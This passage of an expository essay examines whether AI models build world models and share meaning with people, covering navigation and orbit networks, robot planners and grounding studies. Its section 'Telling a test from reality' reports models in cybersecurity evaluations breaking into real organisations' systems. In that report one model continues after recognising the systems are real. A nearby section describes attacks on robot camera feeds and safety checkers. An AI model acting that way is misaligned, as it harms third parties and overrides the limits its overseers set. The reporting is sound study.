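| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
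| Valid routes, detour chance of 1% per turn | 69% | 52% | at least 99% |
| Valid routes, detour chance of 10% per turn | 8% | 3% | at least 99% |
| Valid routes, detour chance of 50% per turn | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, detour chance of 75% per turn | 0% | 0% | 74% |

To create detours, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The training routes for the shortest-path network averaged about 40 tokens. At a 1% chance per turn, a route of that length has about a one in three chance of at least one replacement (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). About 31% of the network's routes failed at this rate. By this rough calculation, a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

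Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each network's map from its directions between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors to routes from the real map at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that occasional errors in following a correct map did not fully explain the network's mistakes.

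The random-walk network did best, perhaps because its training data included many ways of reaching each intersection. It also had 4.7 billion training tokens, compared with 120 million for the shortest-path network. The amount of data probably does not explain the whole difference, since the noisy shortest-path network had 1.7 billion tokens and still could not handle detours. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did poorly.

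### Losing one's place on a good map

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, a September 2026 preprint, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenge the conclusion about the random-walk network. They looked inside the network and found an accurate map. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also activated the representation of one intersection, gave the network a turn as input, and checked which intersection became more active. Activation increased most at the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct intersection was among the top five for 93.3%.

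The network used this map to choose its turns. When Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations to place the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination, it chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 0% without the edit.

They trace the errors to how the network stores its position. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. On average, the angle θ between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48°. Since cos 48° is about 0.67, a signal of strength s for the true intersection also activates its neighbour at about 0.67s. As a simplification, the network picks the neighbour if noise raises the neighbour's activation relative to the true intersection's by more than s(1 − cos θ), or about a third of s. The network is therefore more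 likely to mistake its position when the signal is weak.

The signal weakens on long journeys. The random walks in training rarely left the taxi far from its destination late in a route, but the map-drawing test often did. Many mistakes about position don't cause illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations. Even so, 8.5% of the test routes contained an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, that share fell to 2.7%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

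They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. Both routes in each pair ended at the same intersection, and the network represented that intersection correctly in every case, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, as the continuations took the taxi into unfamiliar conditions. For this network, Vafa and colleagues seem to have mistaken trouble following the map for errors in the map itself.

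Their conclusion holds up better for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-path network, and 17.1% in the noisy one. The 91% and 92% in the table are instead the share of positions along routes that a trained probe identified, so frequent intersections count for more. Beckmann and colleagues used a different decoder and counted each intersection once, and only if its accuracy reached 90%.

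A text assistant could fail in the same way as the random-walk network. It might have learned that each compartment of a pillbox is for a different day and still mistake yesterday's pill for today's, an error that better general knowledge would not fix.

### Predicting orbits without using gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned such a law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

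They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already used this law should need few examples. With the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

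Vafa, Chang and colleagues also trained the model on forces from thousands of other systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) but not on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions.

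A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone may not reveal the mass. The formula test allowed for this by including the true force at two points in each test orbit. The masses stay constant within an orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance.

The same team tested Othello networks on new tasks and found that they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal. A network could get the board wrong and still identify every legal move. Learning to predict moves still taught the networks something useful about the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy at judging which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

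Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together. It learned this imperfectly, and its representation of a circular orbit was a blurred set of points. Because it could not measure distance accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

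Liu and colleagues fixed this by using continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, like Kepler. It represented forces only when they also restricted it to the most recent positions. This makes sense because Newton's law can predict the next position from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × (Δt)²

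Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is a short time step. With a longer history, the network could fit an ellipse to all the earlier points and continue the curve.

Both methods predict an undisturbed orbit accurately. But if a rocket pushes the planet, the old ellipse no longer applies, while the equation still works from the new position and velocity once the push ends. A world model has to predict the effects of actions, so accuracy on undisturbed orbits is not enough to show that a network has a good one.

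The result also weakens the claim that a network cannot learn physics through prediction. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law when they chose their changes. It is much less clear which changes would have a similar effect on a model that learns from ordinary prose.

Large language models are trained on text about Newton's law of gravitation, but this does not guarantee that they will use it. In a small test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 planetary positions from each of five solar systems, with the true force at ten positions per system. Most of the models' force predictions for the other positions were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise this as well as apply the law. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

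### Words for smells and movements

Orbits and taxi routes are easy to write down, but people learn much of what they know about a flower by smelling and handling it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned from text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training also included images.

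The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about how much people experience something through a particular sense, and five were about actions with a particular part of the body. Xu and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, using how well two people agreed with each other as the standard.

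For the first seven dimensions, 16 of the 28 comparisons gave no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. This was true of only four of the 24 comparisons for the senses and two of the 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be harder to learn from text because people describe it less often. The differences between dimensions remained after they controlled for how concrete the words were.

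The models trained with images were closer to people on dimensions related to vision. For each dimension, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly human ratings correlated with ratings of visual experience. The strength of this correlation explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Agreement with people on touch improved along with vision, perhaps because how something looks is a clue to how it feels.

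Training on images is probably not the only reason GPT-4 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did. The two models differ in other ways, and their developer has not published the details of their training. GPT-4 also improved on taste, which had almost no correlation with vision in the human ratings. On taste, the standardised gap between a model's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other was 0.05 for GPT-4 and 2.79 for GPT-3.5, but still 5.03 for Gemini. Training the same network with and without images would test their effect more directly.

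A language model can also reproduce people's ratings of a word without using that information in other tasks. Models match people more closely when asked directly for a sensory or emotional rating. In a comparison without rating questions, no model's correlation with human responses exceeded 0.37, while people's correlation with one another was above 0.9.

### What text supplies

Few of the systems people use in 2026 are strictly language-only. Most accept images or can use tools, and GPT-4 and Gemini were already trained on both text and images. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) reports that image-processing networks trained with language captured every type of human concept attribute it tested, so a network can learn about more than appearance from images and language together. Experiments on text-only models still help show what text contributes, but they can't establish the limits of current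 assistants.

A system trained on images can still be "language-only" in a particular use. The grandmother's assistant may run on a model that has processed millions of photographs of pillboxes, but if the assistant receives only her messages, it has no picture of tonight's box.

Text is a good source of relations that people often write about, such as which towns are near each other, which colours look alike and why patients miss their pills. It is a poorer source of physical know-how that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to press on a stiff lid.

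Researchers still disagree about whether large language models combine what they learn into a coherent model of the world. The Othello and taxi networks show that next-token prediction can produce an accurate internal model, at least when the training data cover a small world thoroughly. The shortest-path networks show that a network can also make excellent predictions without one. Ordinary text covers a far larger world, much less evenly and with many mistakes. Researchers could compare the network's map of Manhattan with the real one, but nobody has a complete list of the states and transitions in a household to check a language model against.

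## What sensors, actions and a body add

Sensors can record much of what writers leave out, such as how hard someone presses on a stiff lid. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière used a thought experiment to ask what a model could gain from such records. In it, scientists of the distant future invent the sensorigraph, a brain implant that records everything its wearer perceives and every movement they make, including speech and writing. Millions of people receive one at birth. Engineers divide the recordings into short clips and train a neural network, the S-model, to predict each clip from the ones before it.

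Given the start of somebody's evening, the S-model could generate the rest, including the sight of the pillbox, the click of the lid and the effort of swallowing, and nobody could tell its output from a real recording. Its representation of "pill" would have as much sensorimotor grounding as possible. But the S-model has never opened a pillbox. It learned to predict a record of other people's lives, much as a language model learns to predict other people's writing, so its sensorimotor grounding does not by itself make its states refer to anything.

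Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does. They place language models, models trained on captioned pictures and the S-model on a continuum. A robot that learned in a real kitchen would also have rich data, but it could change things, find out at once when an attempt had failed, and observe one particular place at one particular time.

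### Data, intervention, failure and location

The S-model has only the rich data. Those data could be very useful, since the wearers' muscle signals would show how to open the stiff lid. But adding another kind of data does not guarantee reference. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match pictures with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that nothing in this training gave its states the function of tracking the world, so they consider a text-only chatbot fine-tuned for truthfulness a better candidate for reference.

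Intervention means changing something and observing the result. To see why it matters, suppose half of the grandmother's evenings are good and half are bad. On good evenings, she swallows the pill 80% of the time without a reminder and 90% with one. On bad evenings, the figures are 20% and 70%. Her daughter can tell which kind of evening it is, and reminds her on 90% of bad evenings but only 10% of good ones. A system that only watches will find these rates of swallowing:

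- With a reminder: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Without a reminder: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

Reminders appear to do slight harm. If the system instead sends the reminders itself, on evenings it picks at random, good and bad evenings will be equally common both with and without reminders. It will then find a rate of 0.8 with a reminder and 0.5 without, matching the invented probabilities in the earlier table of states and actions.

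The S-model could correct some of this error without intervening. The daughter's implant would have recorded what she noticed before she decided to send a reminder, so the S-model could compare evenings that looked alike to her. But if nobody had ever sent the reminder an hour earlier, the S-model could not test whether that worked better. A text assistant could send it earlier, although it would learn the result only from the grandmother's replies.

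Failure can correct a system during training as well as during a task. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects and was told their names, such as "This is a dax". After the objects had moved, it was told to pick up a dax and was rewarded if it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's states came to refer to the virtual objects. The agent had no physical body, but it could fail to pick up the right thing, whereas the S-model can fail only by mispredicting a recording.

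A body also has a location. When a robot's camera faces a table, "this pill" can mean the one in front of the camera. The S-model has learned from millions of kitchens but isn't located in any of them, so when it generates a scene with a pill on a table, that table may not exist.

### What running code supplies

A tool-using agent gets some of these advantages without a body. Suppose the grandmother's assistant can also run code that reads the pillbox's log and changes her reminder schedule. It can intervene by moving a reminder to eight o'clock, then check the log to see when the lid opened. If its code contains a mistake, it gets an error message almost immediately. It also has a limited here and now, made up of the computer's clock and the files and accounts it can reach.

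The agent can correct only the failures that the program checks for. If a reminder fails to send, the program reports an error and the agent can try again, but the program still reports success when the reminder sends and the grandmother ignores it. The agent also gets no richer sensory data unless one of its tools is connected to a sensor.

Tools also make it harder to say which states are about the pill. The log entry might pass through a language model, a memory file and a planning program before the agent decides what to do. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the underlying language model, another component, or the whole system as it works over time. They leave the question open and suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways.

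### How SayCan connected words to skills

If someone tells a language model about a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the room has none or the robot cannot use one. SayCan, an early attempt to solve this problem, combined a language model with a robot that had a fixed list of skills. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe how it chose what to do:

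1. The language model scores each skill's description, such as "pick up the sponge", as the next step for instruction i. This score is p(ℓ|i), where ℓ is the description. Because the model only scores descriptions on the list, it cannot choose a skill that the robot lacks.
2. A learned value function estimates p(c|s,ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its present state s.
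3. The system multiplies the two numbers and chooses the skill with the highest product.
4. The robot performs the skill, the system adds its description to the prompt, and the process repeats until "done" has the highest score.

Suppose the home robot works this way and someone asks it to bring the grandmother her pillbox. The robot is in the hall and can't see the box. The scores in this example are invented.

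| Skill | Usefulness, p(ℓ\|i) | Chance of success, p(c\|s,ℓ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the pillbox | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find the pillbox | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the glass | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Go to the charger | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

Using the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up the pillbox, which is out of reach. Using the value function alone, it would go to its charger. Using both, it first goes to find the pillbox. Once the robot is in front of the pillbox, picking it up might score 0.8 for usefulness and 0.7 for success, giving a product of 0.56.

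Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions with a reward of 1 if the robot completed a skill and 0 if it did not. Three people watched a video of each attempt, and it counted as a success if two of them agreed that the robot had completed the skill. Programs that imitated demonstrations succeeded more often, but Ahn and colleagues still used reinforcement learning to estimate the chance of success, so the value function and the program that moved the arm were sometimes trained in different ways.

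They tested the system on 101 tasks in a real kitchen and report that the success estimates nearly doubled its performance. In early results, it chose a suitable sequence of skills for 70% of the tasks and completed 61%. For 15 long tasks, the figures were 47% and 33%.

Multiplying the scores assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so knocking over a glass counts as no worse than missing it. A successful skill can also do harm. If the grandmother has already taken tonight's pill and someone asks the robot to bring another, both scores could be high. SayCan estimates whether a skill would help with the instruction and whether the robot can do it, but does not separately estimate whether the result would be good for her.

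Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the robot's body grounds SayCan's language model. The model's training did not depend on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the body gave the model's states no new function. The prompt also asked the model for goals, which succeed when the world changes to match them, rather than factual statements, which succeed when they match the world as it is. By their reasoning, there is a stronger case that the value functions are about the kitchen, because their training did depend on whether actions succeeded.

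### Robots that predict what they will see

SayCan estimated whether a skill would work, but did not predict how the kitchen would look afterwards. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, was a step towards robots that predict the results of their actions. Meta first trained it on videos with parts hidden, and it learned to predict representations of the missing parts rather than every pixel. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), this stage used over a million hours of internet video and no information about actions. Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements.

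To plan, the system receives a picture of the desired result. In outline, it considers sequences of movements a₁, …, a_H, predicts the representation ẑ_H that each would lead to, and looks for the sequence that minimises

d(ẑ_H, z_goal)

where z_goal represents the picture and d measures the difference. The researchers used this method to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories. The survey *World Models* adds that the system had no training or reward for the particular tasks.

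The model was trained on about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot video. This fits Patel and Pavlick's suggestion that a little more data may be enough to ground a model. The robot video was also recorded, so the training resembled the S-model's. The arm connected the system to a current place and time only once the system was running.

A robot helping the grandmother would also have to predict her actions, which is harder to test with cups on a table. *V-JEPA 2* reports a score of 39.7 for anticipating the next action on Epic-Kitchens-100, a benchmark based on videos of people in kitchens. This means roughly that the correct action was among the model's top five predictions 40% of the time. The score was higher than those of earlier models built for the task.

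A picture can also describe the goal poorly. If the picture shows an empty compartment in the pillbox, the robot could match it by dropping the pill on the floor.

Other robot models learn to produce actions directly from images and instructions. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images and language with the robot's bodily states and movements. They think this training preserves at least some internal states because those states help the system choose actions that produce a particular result. Their objection to SayCan therefore does not apply to these models.

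The newest systems often predict the future and choose actions in one model, called a world-action model. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds one on V-JEPA's representations. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two others, DreamZero, which controls robots in real time, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, which can take in and produce video, sound and actions. They warn that such a model can pair a plausible future with an unsafe action. For example, it might generate a video of the robot gently handing over the pill while commanding the arm to move too fast.

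### When predictions make danger look safe

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a robot is safe. In one example, a robot approaches an obstacle that it can no longer see. If its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path. The planner then chooses that path, and a short delay in carrying out commands may leave the robot too little time to stop.

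Planning can also make small errors worse, because a planner tends to choose actions whose chances of success the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each with a true 70% chance of success, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chosen plan will typically appear to have about a 95% chance of success, but it will still fail 30% of the time. Comparing more plans would widen the gap between the estimated and true chances.

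A model may also leave out information that matters for safety because its task did not require it. Wang and colleagues note that two situations can have the same predicted reward but call for different safe actions. For example, a robot trained to predict whether a pill will leave its gripper may not learn to represent whether the grandmother is sitting up or lying down. Leaving this out would not lower the robot's measured accuracy, but it could make her more likely to choke.

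People cannot easily see what a compact internal state has left out. Models that generate video are easier to inspect, but Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic picture can hide physical errors. A smooth video of the grandmother drinking might show a glass that never gets emptier.

Sensors can also give the model a false starting point. Dirt on a lens could hide the second pill in a compartment, and an attacker could alter the camera feed to do the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that such an attack on a robot affects more than the label on one image. The model uses the false picture to predict what will happen next, and the robot may then act on that prediction. The robot may also store the result in memory and use it later.

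Some engineers use a world model as a safety check that blocks an action if the model predicts harm. A confident but wrong prediction can make an unsafe action appear certified, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a "predictive safety illusion". They also warn that a series of safe steps can be unsafe as a whole. For example, handing someone one pill may be safe, but doing so twice in an evening may not be.

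As Wang and colleagues argue, how much a check adds depends on how independent it is. If a planner and an independent checker each miss 5% of dangers, both will miss about one danger in 400. If the checker uses the same model as the planner and makes the same mistakes, both will miss one in 20.

Average accuracy can be misleading. If 1% of a robot's actions are dangerous, a checker that approves everything will be right 99% of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore want evaluations to count unsafe plans that the system accepts and actions that turn out unsafe after the model predicted they would be safe.

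### What a camera cannot show

Some facts that matter to the grandmother are not visible. If she holds out her hand for the pill, she may be agreeing to take it, or she may have stopped objecting because the robot keeps offering it. A camera can record the movement, but whether she consents depends on what she understands and whether she feels free to refuse.

The same is true of a promise. If her daughter promised last week that nobody would mention the pills at dinner, the kitchen might look no different tonight. The robot could only learn of the promise if it had heard the conversation or someone told it. The text assistant might know more than the robot if the promise is in its messages. Words are often the best evidence of promises, permissions and plans, even though people can lie about them or change their minds.

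A more sensitive camera would help the robot distinguish a heart pill from a vitamin, but not find out whether the grandmother had agreed with her doctor to stop taking the heart pill.

### Telling a test from reality

A system can also be wrong about where it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which AI models had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into simulated computer systems. According to their prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

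Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Three organisations were affected. The models at first treated the real systems as part of the exercise, but they differed in how they responded to signs that the systems were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 assumed in four runs that a real company was its intended target. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company's system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four for that reason.
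- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its planned action would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if it was on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that certified its secure connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When automated programs outside the test responded to what it had done, it took them for part of the evaluation.
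- An internal research model assumed for most of its run that the systems were simulated. It later noticed that one of them had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

A robot's camera gives it some evidence about its surroundings that does not come from the prompt. These models had such evidence too, but they had to weigh it against what the people running the test had explicitly told them. Anthropic notes that simulated targets often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

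Suppose a prompt makes a model 99.9% confident that it is in a simulation, and the model then finds evidence that is 50 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds that its surroundings are real rise from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. If continuing is worth 1 in a simulation and −100 in reality, its expected value is about 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or roughly −4. The model should therefore stop and ask, even though it should still think it is probably in a simulation.

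Like the models, the people at Anthropic and Irregular wrongly assumed that the test machines had no internet access. They could have checked this shared assumption, and Anthropic says that testing every possible route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Opus 4.7 presents a different problem, because it correctly recognised that the systems were real and still continued. Anthropic says it found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic published this account while it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It also cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison between models.

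### Three systems and one pill

The table compares the text assistant, the same assistant with access to the pillbox's log, and the home robot on an evening when the grandmother is due to take her pill.

| | Language-only system | Tool-using agent | Embodied system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about tonight | Her message | Her message and the time the lid opened | Images of the box, the pill and her hand |
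| What it can change | What she reads | What she reads, her reminder schedule and other software settings | The position of the pill, the glass and its own camera |
| Failure it can detect at once | None, unless she replies | A reminder that did not send or a log that will not open | A grip that slipped or a pill that fell |
| Its here and now | The current conversation | The clock, files and accounts it can reach | The part of the kitchen that its sensors cover |
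| A likely mistake | Treating "yes, taken" as proof | Counting an opened lid as a dose | Counting a hand at her mouth as a swallow |
| Evidence of her consent | What she has written | What she has written, including any notes it can open | What she says and does nearby, if it can interpret them |

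## Sharing: when people and machines have the same model

Suppose the home robot logs tonight's heart pill as "not taken" because the pill is lying on the kitchen table. The grandmother's daughter reads the log. Her mother's old electronic pillbox counted a pill as taken once it left the box, and she assumes the robot does the same. She finds tonight's compartment empty, decides the log must be out of date and goes home. The entry is correct, and she would have acted on it if she had known what "taken" meant in the robot's log.

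### Three meanings of "shared"

Two models have the same content when they distinguish the same states and give the same probabilities for moving between them. Suppose the daughter and the robot both use the two-state model from the earlier table, in which the grandmother either has or has not swallowed the pill. They share a model in this sense, but the grandmother still has not taken the pill.

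Two different models are translatable when some rule turns the states of one into the states of the other and keeps the predictions intact. Suppose the robot distinguishes "in the box", "out of the box but not swallowed" and "swallowed", while the daughter keeps her two states. A rule f turns both of the robot's unswallowed states into her "not swallowed". It keeps the predictions intact if, for every robot state s, action a and daughter's state h,

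Σ T_robot(s′|s,a) = T_daughter(h|f(s),a)

where the sum covers every robot state s′ that f turns into h. In the earlier table, a reminder gave an 80% chance that she would swallow the pill. If the robot has found that a reminder works 90% of the time when the pill is on the table and 70% of the time when it is in the box, the equation fails. The daughter's 80% is then right only as an average.

This translation works in only one direction, because "not swallowed" doesn't specify where the pill is. A log of lid openings records "removed" whether the pill is on the table or in her stomach, so no rule can recover the daughter's states from it.

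A model is mutually known when each party relies on it and knows that the other does too. The daughter lacked this kind of sharing, and identical content or a perfect translation rule would not have given it to her.

### Common ground

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis described common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nobody works through an endless series of thoughts, so Lewis explained common knowledge through public events. If the grandmother swallows her pill while she and her daughter are looking at each other, each has reason to believe that the pill has gone down and that the other has the same reason. If the daughter watches unseen from the hall, both know about the pill, but the grandmother doesn't know that her daughter knows, and may still ring later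 to tell her.

Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher, developed a looser notion for conversation called common ground, which is what the speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. He represented it as the set C of situations that the speakers have not yet ruled out. When someone asserts P and nobody objects, the new set is C ∩ P, the situations in C in which P is true.

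Before the grandmother writes, C contains three situations: the pill is in the box, on the table or in her stomach. Her message leaves one situation if "taken" means swallowed, and two if it means removed from the box. If the daughter and the assistant read the word differently, they now have different sets, and nothing in the conversation has shown them this.

People guard against this by checking. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described the process in 1991 and called it grounding (communicative grounding in the earlier table). Speakers look for evidence that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Brennan co-wrote, notes that the standard varies. Air traffic control may demand perfect accuracy, while strangers in a checkout queue need only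 be polite. Partners who keep talking about the same things also settle on short names that only they would understand. In the paper's experiment, two people ended up calling one basket the "scary rodent".

### Reacting to the same object

Checking cannot remove every ambiguity. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" in an unknown language while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and Quine argued that everything the speaker does will fit all three meanings. Rane and colleagues use the example to argue that a chatbot's fluent English does not show that it has the concepts people express with the same words. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

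"Taken" is an easier case than "gavagai", because its two meanings, "removed" and "swallowed", differ whenever a pill ends up on the table. But such evenings may be rare. If the grandmother swallows the pill she removes on 95% of evenings, an assistant that learns the word from 20 evenings has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing one when the meanings differ. Asking whether a pill left on the table counts as taken would be enough to distinguish them.

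Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, asked how a thought comes to be about a rabbit rather than the light that reaches the eye. His answer was triangulation, in which two creatures react to something and to each other's reactions. The object of their thought lies where the lines of cause and effect leading to each of them meet. If a pill rolls off the table and both the daughter and the robot turn towards it, the lines meet at the pill.

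The text assistant is connected to tonight's pill only through the grandmother's message. If the daughter has read the same message and knows nothing else, she and the assistant are triangulating on the message rather than the pill, and they could agree completely about an evening that neither has any independent access to. Triangulation also leaves part of Quine's problem unsolved. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so two observers who turn towards the same place could still divide up what they see differently.

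### How often language models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often a language model tries to establish shared understanding in the ways Clark and Brennan described. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then sorted the messages. A clarification asks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more information, and an acknowledgement only signals understanding. The table gives each kind's share of messages, to the nearest percent.

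| Conversation | Follow-ups: people | Follow-ups: GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgements: people | Acknowledgements: GPT-3.5 | Clarifications: people | Clarifications: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 28% | 11% | 13% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Teaching English | 12% | 12% | 17% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Persuasion | 8% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the gap to training on human preferences. In one widely used preference dataset, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The more they trained an open model on such data, the less the placement of its questions and acknowledgements matched people's. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more raised its follow-ups in the support conversations from 11% to 42% of messages,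 far above the human rate. Its few clarifications still came in the wrong places.

In a later study of real use, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and models in 2% of theirs. Users also made about 16 times as many follow-up requests as models did. These figures compare groups with different roles, since users give the instructions and models respond to them. In another collection, where people played the assistant, they too asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. A clearer difference was that models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

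Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 real requests. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a suitable question in about 2% of the cases that called for one. The answer key is imperfect because it comes from a program that forecasts how users will respond. That program is only moderately better than chance over all requests, though the researchers kept only its highest-confidence forecasts.

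Newer models do ask questions, but they often ask when they don't need to or fail to ask when they should. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous.

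Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *AM-Bench* which gaps are the most dangerous. They ran five models in four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs, and blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints. Agents finished far fewer tasks when the goal was unclear. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that the questions agents asked could help complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the violations.

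A likely reason is that an agent can't proceed without a goal but can proceed without knowing a constraint. An assistant that has to renew a prescription will ask which pharmacy to use because it needs one to continue. If nobody has told it that the daughter must approve any change of dose, it can carry on without noticing that anything is missing.

### Confirmation without common ground

Asking and confirming are only the visible part of grounding. Zeng and colleagues tested what they lead to, using 89 pairs made up of two people, two copies of GPT-5.2, or one of each. One partner described 12 baskets in order, and the other had to find them among 16. Each pair did four rounds with the same baskets.

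Pairs of people began at 80% accuracy, passed 90% by the fourth round and used fewer words each time. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and fell steeply. When two copies of GPT-5.2 worked together, accuracy fell from 92% to 77%, although they confirmed nearly every placement by repeating the whole description. Sometimes the model added new details to a description that had already worked, or began describing the baskets in the wrong order.

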